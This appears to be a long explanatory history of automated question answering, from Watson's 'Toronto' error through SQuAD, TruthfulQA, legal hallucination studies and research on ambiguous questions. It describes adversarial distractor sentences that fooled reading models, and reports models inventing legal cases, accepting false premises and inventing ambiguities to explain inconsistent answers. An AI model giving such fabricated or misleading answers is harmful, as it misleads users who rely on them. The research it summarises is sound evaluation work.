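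The human rows aren't directly comparable with Watson's results. Winners could answer only when they beat two opponents to the buzzer, whereas IBM ran Watson on test questions without competition. Jennings might have attempted many more clues if he had been playing alone, possibly with lower precision. The curve is much better evidence of how Watson improved over PIQUANT than of how it compares with people.

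Watson's weights also depended on the kind of question used in training. When IBM tried the 2010 system on TREC questions, it got 51% right before adaptation and 67% after the team added components for TREC and retrained the ranking on those questions. A confidence estimate learned from quiz clues could presumably go wrong on other kinds of questions too, but these results measure only accuracy, not calibration.

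### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson made its best-known mistake at the end of the first game of its televised match in February 2011, which it went on to win. In the category U.S. Cities, the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The answer is Chicago. Watson responded "What is Toronto?????", and IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* explains that the five question marks meant Watson had very little confidence in its answer.

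Reports differ on how low Watson's confidence in "Toronto" was. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) put it at about 30%, and Good Morning America attributed the same figure to David Ferrucci, who led the project. Mind Matters (2019) quotes a writer of a book on the contest who put Toronto at 14% and Chicago, Watson's second choice, at 11%. He added that Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue. In the final round, however, every player has to respond.

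According to Rashid, Ferrucci said Watson had learned to give the show's category names little weight because they are often only loosely related to the answers. Several places in the United States are also called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. If the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city", Watson would have scored American cities higher.

Watson lost only $947 on the clue. Its lead is a better explanation for the small bet than its low confidence in Toronto, the reason Rashid's article gives. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* gives the scores before the final clue as $36,681 for Watson and $5,400 for its closest rival. If the game followed the rules that Ferrucci and colleagues set out, players bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so Watson had not yet considered Toronto when it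 placed the bet.

The question marks are better evidence than the bet of a useful self-report, but one low-confidence error is not enough to establish that the confidence was well calibrated. Earlier in the same game, Watson had 32% confidence in an answer about items stolen from a museum, announced that it was going to guess, and was right. A well-calibrated system should be right on about a third of such guesses, and checking this requires many of them.

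### Neural networks that read a passage

Watson needed a large team to build and combine its many components. In the following years, researchers turned to neural networks that learned to find answers directly from examples. Training them required many questions with marked answers, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) provided in *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote more than 100,000 questions about them. The answer to each question was a span, a continuous stretch of words in the paragraph.

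SQuAD scores answers in two ways. Exact match counts an answer only if it is identical to one that a person marked, apart from small differences such as punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the marked answer is "Nicole Kidman" and a system returns "actress Nicole Kidman", two of the three words returned are correct, and the answer includes both marked words. F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1)/(2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while exact match is 0.

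Rajpurkar and his colleagues' system, which used hand-designed features, reached an F1 of 51.0%, against 86.8% for people. Neural networks quickly closed the gap. In 2018 Devlin, Chang and colleagues reported an F1 of 93.2% for *BERT*, a network that Google had first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. They gave the human score as 91.2%.

These scores were for systems that were given the right paragraph. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) combined a neural reader with a search of all of Wikipedia. The reader found the exact answer to about 70% of SQuAD's questions when given the correct paragraph, but to fewer than 30% when the system had to search for the text first. Some of the drop came from questions that make little sense without their paragraph. Even so, a high SQuAD score did not mean that a system could answer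 questions from a whole encyclopedia.

### One distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether the networks had learned to read the passage or only to match words. They ended each paragraph with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer.

One paragraph mentioned that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. To write a distracting sentence, Jia and Liang changed the names and numbers in the question, invented an answer of the same type, and turned the result into a statement: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar of such sentences. A leading network had correctly answered "John Elway", but it answered "Jeff Dean" when this sentence was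 added to the paragraph.

Adding a distracting sentence lowered the average F1 of 16 published systems from 75% to 36%. The 36% is a worst-case figure, because Jia and Liang tried several versions of the sentence on each system and used the one that lowered its score most. People's scores fell much less, from 92.6% to 79.5%.

Training on such examples helped one network only against the same kind of alteration. Its score on the altered paragraphs rose from about 35% to 70%, but when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained network scored only 39%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to recognize the fake answers used in training, which would not help with a misleading sentence in a real document.

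### Questions that the passage does not answer

In the original SQuAD, every paragraph contained the answer to its question, and the networks relied on this. A typical network assigned each word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end, then returned the span with the highest combined probability. The start probabilities always added up to 100% across the paragraph, and so did the end probabilities, so the network would return a span even if the paragraph had nothing to do with the question.

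*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which no longer guaranteed that the paragraph contained the answer to each question. Crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 new questions that seemed answerable from the paragraph but were not. One paragraph mentioned a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph does not answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a plausible wrong answer.

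Nearly half of the test questions were unanswerable, and the only correct response to those was to decline. A system that always extracted a span could score at most 51%, and one that always declined would score 48.9%. The strongest system tested in the paper was trained on unanswerable questions and could decline when its estimated probability of "no answer" was high enough, but its F1 was only 66.3%, compared with 89.5% for people. A very similar system had scored 86% on the original SQuAD.

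Later networks did far better on SQuAD 2.0. BERT reached 83.1% in 2018, and a year later Lan, Chen and colleagues reported 92.2% for its successor *ALBERT*, above the human score. Extractive systems could therefore learn to decline when a paragraph lacked the answer. But this skill might not carry over to other kinds of questions, because the systems had trained on tens of thousands of unanswerable questions written in the same way as those in the test, and Jia and Liang's retrained network had failed when they moved a sentence. SQuAD 2.0 also did not test questions with several reasonable readings, which became the subject of AmbigQA in 2020.

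### Checking an extracted answer

These systems could usually show the passage an answer came from, which made their errors easier to catch than a wrong number from a database query or an invented fact from a language model. A reader who saw "Jeff Dean" next to its source sentence would notice that the sentence was about a different game, and a reader of the treaty paragraph would see that the Bald Eagle Protection Act dated from 1940. This helped only if the designers displayed the passage and the user read it.

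Support from a source document also did not guarantee that the source was correct or that its facts were still current. The articles in TREC's 2002 collection ended in 2000, and the assessors accepted Nicole Kidman as Tom Cruise's wife because the articles supported it, although the couple had divorced in 2001. A reader could have suspected that the answer was out of date only from the article's date.

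A refusal is harder to check than an answer. To confirm a NIL in the 2002 track, a reader would have had to search about a million articles for an answer that might not be there. AI summaries in search engines contain new sentences instead of a copied span, so the reader also has to check that each sentence has the same meaning as its source.

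## Answers from a model's memory, 2019 to 2024

The networks that competed on SQuAD copied their answers from a passage. From 2019, researchers also tested language models without a passage, so the models could answer only from what they had retained from their training text. Chatbots still answer this way when they have no search tool.

### Closed-book question answering

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared answering from memory to a closed-book exam. They used T5, a Google model that had learned to fill gaps in web text. Given "President Franklin … born … January 1882", for example, it had to supply "D. Roosevelt was" and "in". They then trained T5 on questions paired with short answers and tested it on new questions. To say when Roosevelt was born, the model had to produce the date from its weights.

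The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions. The first two sets come from web searches and the third from quiz leagues.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
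| T5, 11 billion, extra training | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Best system with document search | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Scores rose with every increase in the number of parameters, or weights. The extra training focused on facts by using Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out.

Exact-match scoring understated T5's accuracy. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the scoring had marked wrong and found that 57 were not clear errors. Some were correct but worded differently or missing from the list of accepted answers. Others responded to questions whose answer depends on the date, such as who is the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland. After allowing for these cases, the researchers estimated the model's accuracy at 57.8%.

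OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, could answer questions after seeing a few sample questions and answers in its prompt, without the extra training on questions. It had about 175 billion parameters, 16 times as many as the largest T5. Each increase in size had brought more correct answers, so it was reasonable to hope that a large enough model would rarely be wrong.

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, another language model, had trouble retaining details and answering questions about those it had retained. Roberts and colleagues themselves warned that T5 produced realistic-looking false answers when it was uncertain. They added that training did not guarantee that a model would learn a particular fact, and that nobody could directly update or remove a fact afterward. LUNAR's operators, by contrast, could correct a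 wrong figure by editing one entry in a table.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's success on a question depends on how many training documents are relevant to it. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. This is a rough measure of relevance. When they read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some related information.

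Even so, the relationship was strong. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

People who could read the necessary background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so question difficulty does not explain why models do worse on rare facts.

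Kandpal and colleagues also tested the link by changing the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of quiz questions. The second model did much worse on questions that many documents had covered. It did only slightly worse on questions with few documents, because the first model had mostly failed those too. The deletions shrank the collection by about 30% and shortened training by the same proportion, which made the second model slightly weaker in general. A third model, trained with a random 30% removed, would have shown how much of the drop came from this general weakening.

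Adding more web text would probably not have helped much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others.

Counting documents requires access to the training text, which OpenAI did not release for GPT-3. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) therefore measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The paper used about 14,000 questions generated from a public database, covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

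Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, so a correct answer does not always show that the model has stored the fact. A model can often work out a person's nationality from the name, and "red" is a decent guess when the question asks for a color. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country hardly varied with the subject's popularity, whereas accuracy on questions about directors clearly rose with it.

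The two papers differed on how much larger models would help. On Mallen and colleagues' 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, not much below GPT-3's 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points, even for rare facts. The results are compatible if that gain is small. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, or two million terabytes at two bytes each, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents (their introduction gives 10¹⁵ for a similar goal). The estimate is very uncertain because it extends the trend to nearly six million times the size of the largest model tested, but even a model with 10¹⁵ parameters was far too large to build.

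Retrieval helped more. When given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 working from memory on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. But on popular subjects, the retrieved paragraph sometimes caused GPT-3 to answer incorrectly. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved text only when the subject was obscure, which improved accuracy and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

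The pattern persisted in GPT-4. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that its accuracy was lower for moderately known subjects than for well-known ones, and lower still for obscure ones. "Well-known" is relative to the field, since GPT-4 correctly answered only 16% of questions about even the most popular subjects in the academic category. Models have improved since then, but overall scores such as those on AA-Omniscience do not show how much the gap between common and rare facts has narrowed. Later statistical work, covered below with guessing and declining to answer, explains why models so often make errors on facts that appear only once in the training text.

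### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

A model trained to predict web text may also answer a question with a popular myth because the myth appears often in its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers imitative falsehoods and expected them to become more common as models got better at predicting text.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on topics such as health, law and conspiracy theories, choosing ones that some people would answer wrongly. GPT-3 repeated one common error when it answered a question about cracking your knuckles by warning of arthritis. The researchers tested the first batch of questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, leaving 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. Because of this selection, GPT-3's score is not an estimate of how often it was wrong in everyday use.

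GPT-3 did best among the models, giving true answers 58% of the time when its prompt encouraged truthfulness. A person scored 94% on 250 of the questions, but had internet access, while the model answered from memory.

An answer counted as true if it made no false statement, and "No comment" therefore passed. Lin and colleagues also judged whether each answer was informative. Their results for GPT-3, in percent, show how much this matters:

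| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, truthfulness prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

The paper's best-known finding is that true answers became rarer as the model grew. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly between the smallest version and the largest. The larger versions mainly gave fewer harmless non-answers. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The truthfulness prompt increased the share of true answers largely by producing more non-answers. With it, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared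 with 87% for the person.

Non-answers do not fully explain why larger models were less truthful. In a multiple-choice version, where the models could not avoid the question, larger models still did worse. Truthfulness also fell with size on the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues had not tried out on GPT-3. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions probably did not cause the decline.

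The trend did not hold for all later models. Lin and colleagues later added results for models from 2021 and 2022, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These models did better than the original GPT-3, and among the largest versions of several models, scores rose with size. WebGPT did best but still fell well short of the person. Larger versions of an Anthropic model still did worse than smaller ones, unless they were also trained to behave as if prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, in which case they did better. This suggests that the original finding applied to models trained only to predict text, not to large models in general.

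A TruthfulQA score now reveals little about a new model. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have seen them in training. Developers can also train a model to reject a list of well-known myths without making it more accurate on anything else. Lin and colleagues cautioned that a high score would not show that a model was truthful in a specialized field.

### Invented case law

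Law was the first specialized field where invented answers became a public issue. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in Manhattan federal court, a lawyer faced sanctions over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such errors were by asking four models about 15,000 real federal cases, 5,000 from each of the three levels of the court system. The models had to answer from memory. The hallucination rate was the share of *all* questions that a model answered wrongly, so declining to answer lowered it. Where the answers could be checked against legal records, the rate was 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between.

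The table shows GPT-4's hallucination rate by type of question and level of court.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the (majority) opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

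The first row exaggerates the difference between courts because the question included the case's citation, which shows that a case comes from the Supreme Court but not which of the 94 district courts decided it. GPT-4 did hardly better than chance when asked whether a court affirmed or reversed a decision. All four models were less accurate on lower courts overall, and most people's legal disputes never reach the Supreme Court.

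No database listed the cases' central holdings (the legal rules they established), so Dahl and colleagues asked each question about them twice and had GPT-4 check whether the answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. Two consistent answers could still both be wrong, which is why the table includes the words "at least". However, a 60% contradiction rate guarantees only that at least 30% of the individual answers were false, because only one answer in each contradictory pair has to be wrong.

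As with general knowledge, models generally did better on famous cases. Most made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, which Dahl and colleagues identified from citations between cases. Errors were most common on the Court's oldest and newest decisions and least common on those from 1953 to 1969. The models did worse on the D.C. Circuit than on any other appeals court, although it is often considered the most influential.

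Dahl and colleagues found that the phrasing of a request sometimes greatly changed how often a model hallucinated. GPT-4 hallucinated 0.1% of the time when asked directly for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, but 64% of the time when the prompt began with sample questions and answers. GPT-4 is unlikely to have known real quotations from nearly all these cases, so it probably declined most of the direct requests. The samples always gave an answer, and GPT-4 probably followed their example.

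The models also often accepted false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked about dissents that the named judge had never written, and asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that still stood. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and gave a year for 53% of the imaginary overrulings. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but often because it claimed that the case or the judge did not exist. In a separate test, with three sample answers in the prompt, it also denied the existence of every real case, so its rarely accepting false premises is not evidence of legal knowledge.

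These figures are for 2023 models that answered without access to documents. They do not apply to legal research tools that retrieve cases before answering. The comparison with search engines and databases covers those tools' errors.

### More answers and fewer refusals

If users could tell which questions a model was likely to get wrong, they could check only those answers. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined whether mistakes were becoming easier for users to predict as models advanced. It compared earlier models with later ones that were larger and had more training in following instructions.

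The later models did better on difficult tasks, but they avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but the models still made some errors on them, and people did not always notice. Users therefore could not rely on the answers at any level of difficulty. Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision was not the solution, because people trusted the models too much and failed to recognize wrong results.

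A model that attempts more questions can be more accurate overall but harder to rely on, as with the invented Systems A and B. Whether this is progress depends on how easily a user can catch a wrong answer.

The *Nature* paper did not cover the newest models of its time, but Zhou and colleagues separately published dozens of examples of similar failures in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They described these examples as anecdotal. Because the examples were selected, they can show that the problem still existed but not whether it had become rarer.

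Some developers have since reversed the decline in refusals. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in October 2026, nearly always declined or gave a partly correct answer when it did not have the full one. Large models can therefore learn to decline questions they cannot answer, and the trend that Zhou and colleagues found was due more to how developers had trained models up to that point than to any fixed effect of size.

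## Ambiguous, incomplete and wrongly premised questions, 2020 to 2026

The tests of a model's memory mostly assumed that each question had one right answer. Many questions people type into a search engine are ambiguous, incomplete or based on a false assumption, and a model can answer these badly even if it answers clear questions on the same subject well.

### How many search questions have several readings

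Natural Questions, one of the sets that Roberts and colleagues used to test T5, consists of real Google searches. For *AmbigQA* (2020), Min and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. If a question had several answers, the annotators wrote a more specific version of the question for each answer. More than half of the questions were ambiguous. Zhang, Knox and Choi put the share at about 56% in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024). The ambiguous questions in their test set had an average of 3.7 answers.

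Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions by what makes them ambiguous. "Who was the president?" lacks a date, "Who is Ben Stone?" fits several characters with that name, and "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity visible in the wording, as in "Who won?", from ambiguity that only someone who knows the subject would notice. A system can respond to "Who won?" with a general request for more detail, but to notice the ambiguity about Annie and ask a useful question, it has to know that there are several versions.

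The 56% also depends on how finely the annotators divided meanings. One question asks when the First World War broke out, which could mean politically or militarily, but most people who ask would presumably be happy with one date. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used very little of AmbigQA, partly because the dataset's annotators had applied inconsistent standards. The figure is better evidence of how many questions have more than one defensible answer than of how often a system should ask users what they meant.

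### What vague questions do to test scores

"Who is the richest club in the championship?" is a question from Natural Questions. It leaves open:

- which championship it means, since many sports and countries have one
- what makes a club the richest, such as its revenue, its market value or its owner's wealth
- which year it is about

Two possible leagues, three measures of wealth and ten seasons would already give 60 readings. GPT-4o's answer, "Leicester City", counted as an error because the expected answer is "Manchester City". But "the Championship" is the name of English football's second division. If the question meant that division, GPT-4o may well have been right, because Leicester has played there in recent years, while Manchester City has not since the division took that name in 2004.

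To measure how much such questions matter, Huang and colleagues had a language model sort 3,824 questions from four standard tests into fully specified and underspecified ones. It classed 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions as underspecified and 53.4% of those in a harder test called FRAMES, with the other two tests in between. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions. The rewriting model was given the expected answer and had to make the question specific enough to lead to it. Each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. The table gives their F1 scores in percent, which allow partial credit for overlapping words.

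| Test | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception, Gemini on TriviaQA, also rose when a language model graded the answers instead.

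Published error rates therefore include some errors caused by differences of interpretation rather than lack of knowledge. The effect on a whole test is roughly the share of underspecified questions times the gain from rewriting them. For GPT-4o, that is 0.534 × 17.2, or about 9 points, on FRAMES and 0.159 × 7.8, or about 1 point, on TriviaQA. Rankings may change too. Gemini led GPT-4o on the original questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA but trailed on the rewritten ones. However, the two models answered different rewrites, so the change may reflect who rewrote the questions.

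The nine-point figure is probably too high. The added details could hint at the answer, even though Huang and colleagues found little word overlap between the two. The model that sorted the questions agreed with existing labels only 71% of the time on one set and 77% on another. Some expected answers were also wrong. One question asks for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals, and the expected answer is "Operation Neptune", which was the naval part of the Normandy landings. A rewriter who has to make that answer fit must change what the question asks.

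Vague wording also does not explain many of the errors. GPT-4o still fell about 27% short of full marks on rewritten questions from Natural Questions, under the more lenient grading.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie tested whether models ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. They gave ten models from 2023 to 2025 a set of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models answered the questions in one condition and classified each question as ambiguous or unambiguous in another. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

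| Model | Ambiguous questions it labeled ambiguous | Clear questions it labeled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it met with a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

Most models correctly labeled the majority of ambiguous questions, but every model asked for clarification in fewer than 5% of its answers to them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

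The evidence that models can recognize ambiguity is weaker than the first column suggests. Qwen2.5-14B labeled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its labels barely distinguished the two. Even the best models at this, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applied the label to ambiguous questions only about 24 percentage points more often than to clear ones. In the answering condition, the instruction to answer directly may also have discouraged clarifying questions.

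The models asked for clarification even less often when given retrieved Wikipedia passages. Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, where the answer may depend on something a passage can't supply, such as which version of *Annie* the user saw.

Asking for clarification is also pointless if the model can't answer the clarified question. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 55% of the specific versions of ambiguous questions, and it got every version right for only 21% of the ambiguous questions. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that models often lacked the knowledge to answer, in which case declining is the better reply. Models in that study sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain why their answers varied. AbstentionBench, which tests whether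 models decline to answer, also includes underspecified questions. One instruction in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) is to ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that the model can reliably give.

Developers can train a model to ask for clarification. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provided 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a suitable clarifying question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a small model trained on ambiguous questions about tables asked for clarification on 9.4% of the questions in Natural Questions and 5.6% of those in TriviaQA. Given the search "who won oscar for best director this month", it asked which year the user meant. Annotators judged far more of Natural Questions to be ambiguous, 56%, but many of the extra interpretations they found would not have interested the person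 asking.

### Why models rarely ask

One explanation is that raters prefer direct answers. In post-training, people often compare two replies, and developers train the model to produce more like the preferred one. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found questions in about 14% of preferred replies and 18% of rejected ones. It also found that, in simulated emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of the open model Mistral's messages before preference training to 16% after. Requests for clarification were too rare to show a trend, at 0.5% before and 0.9% after, compared with 3% for the people in the original conversations. So raters seem to prefer replies without questions, but the study gives little evidence on whether their preferences reduced clarifying questions in particular.

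Zhang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from showing raters only a single reply. Raters then have to compare a complete answer with a clarifying question without seeing what the question would lead to. The researchers therefore simulated users who replied to the clarifying question, and scored each reply by how many users finally got the answer they wanted.

Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?" and each means a different version. A direct answer satisfies one of them. If the model can name all three actresses, a clarifying question satisfies everyone and is rated higher. If it can name only one, asking also satisfies just one user, and the researchers broke such ties in favor of answering directly. Models trained on these comparisons had an F1 about 5% higher than models trained on ordinary ratings, and were about 3% more accurate in deciding when to ask. This shows that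 a different rating method can teach a model to ask, but not that ordinary ratings caused commercial chatbots' habit of answering without asking. Zhang and colleagues themselves call that explanation speculation.

Standard tests also encourage guessing, because they end after one reply and give no credit for a clarifying question. Su and Cardie also blame training rewards, but they do not test this explanation.

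Questions also take up the user's time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested systems that had to work out what a speaker was referring to, and reduced their reward for each question they asked. One system that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time and earned a reward of 0.486, while a system that never asked was right 79.2% of the time and earned 0.584. Another system learned to ask in every ambiguous case and in no clear one. Researchers choose the penalty in such experiments, so it is weak evidence of how much a real user minds one more question.

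### Separating doubt about the question from doubt about the facts

A low confidence score alone doesn't show whether a model is unsure what the user means or unsure of the facts. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separated the two with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer *A* whose possible values have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

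H(*A*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A certain answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If *C* is the clarification of the question, then

H(*A*) = I(*A*;*C*) + H(*A*|*C*).

H(*A*|*C*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. I(*A*;*C*), the mutual information, is the amount that clarification removes.

If a user asks "Who is the president of this country?" and could equally well mean either of two countries, a model that can name both presidents gives each name a probability of 50%, so H(*A*) is 1 bit. Once the user names the country, H(*A*) falls to 0. A question about the birth year of a minor poet has only one reading, but H(*A*) is also 1 bit if the model gives each of two years a probability of 50%. Clarifying that question would not reduce H(*A*).

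| | H(*A*) | I(*A*;*C*) | H(*A*\|*C*) | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely readings, each with a sure answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ask |
| One reading, two equally likely answers | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Look it up or decline |

The model's confidence in its best answer is 50% in both rows. Real questions can combine both kinds of doubt. If the model always gives the same name for one country's president but splits evenly between two names for the other's, its answers have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and H(*A*) is 1.5 bits. Clarifying which country is meant would leave 0 bits half the time and 1 bit half the time, an average of 0.5, so it removes 1 bit on average.

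To estimate these quantities, Hou and colleagues have a model write possible clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and add each one to the question in turn. I(*A*;*C*) is high if the answers change from one clarification to the next, and H(*A*|*C*) is high if they vary under the same clarification. Two readings that lead to the same answer add nothing to I(*A*;*C*), which is sensible because the user doesn't need to choose between them.

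Doubt that survives clarification isn't always missing knowledge. "Will this fair coin land heads?" is perfectly clear, and someone who knew everything about fair coins would still be at 1 bit. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, therefore use three terms. With *M* for the version of the model that gives the answer, their formula amounts to

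H(*A*) = I(*A*;*C*|*M*) + H(*A*|*C*,*M*) + I(*A*;*M*).

The first term measures the uncertainty that clarification would remove. H(*A*|*C*,*M*) measures the randomness that remains in each version's answers after clarification, and I(*A*;*M*) measures disagreement between versions, which better training could reduce.

They tested how well each quantity separates ambiguous from clear questions, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On AmbigQA, total uncertainty scored 52% to 53%, while the clarification term scored 60% to 67%. On another set, which paired 1,000 questions with deliberately damaged copies, the clarification term scored 77% to 79%. The decomposition is better than a plain confidence score at finding ambiguous questions, but it still misses many of them.

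All of these terms depend on the model's own probabilities and on the readings it generates. If a model assigns all its probability to a wrong answer, its entropy is zero. If it has no information about a second version of *Annie*, the method won't find that ambiguity.

### Correct figures that answer a different question

People asking about money often leave out a detail that changes the answer. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, studied questions about Indian mutual funds, where they could compute the right answer for each possible meaning. A user might ask "What are the returns of this fund?" without saying whether they hold its Direct or Regular plan, which have different fees. One fund had returned 14.72% a year over three years in its Direct plan and 13.97% in its Regular plan, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on a million rupees invested.

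In one experiment, three models answered questions using a data record. They gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 when the record contained all the candidate figures with clear labels, and 96 out of 126 when it contained only a vaguely labelled figure that was not the one the question asked for. For example, GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), but that figure was the month's change in assets. The actual inflow was 29,329 crore.

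That answer would pass a check against the data, because the number is in the record. The prompt told the models to use any data provided, which probably made them more likely to use the figure. But GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, gave only 38 wrong answers out of 126 under the same conditions and mostly pointed out the gap or asked a question.

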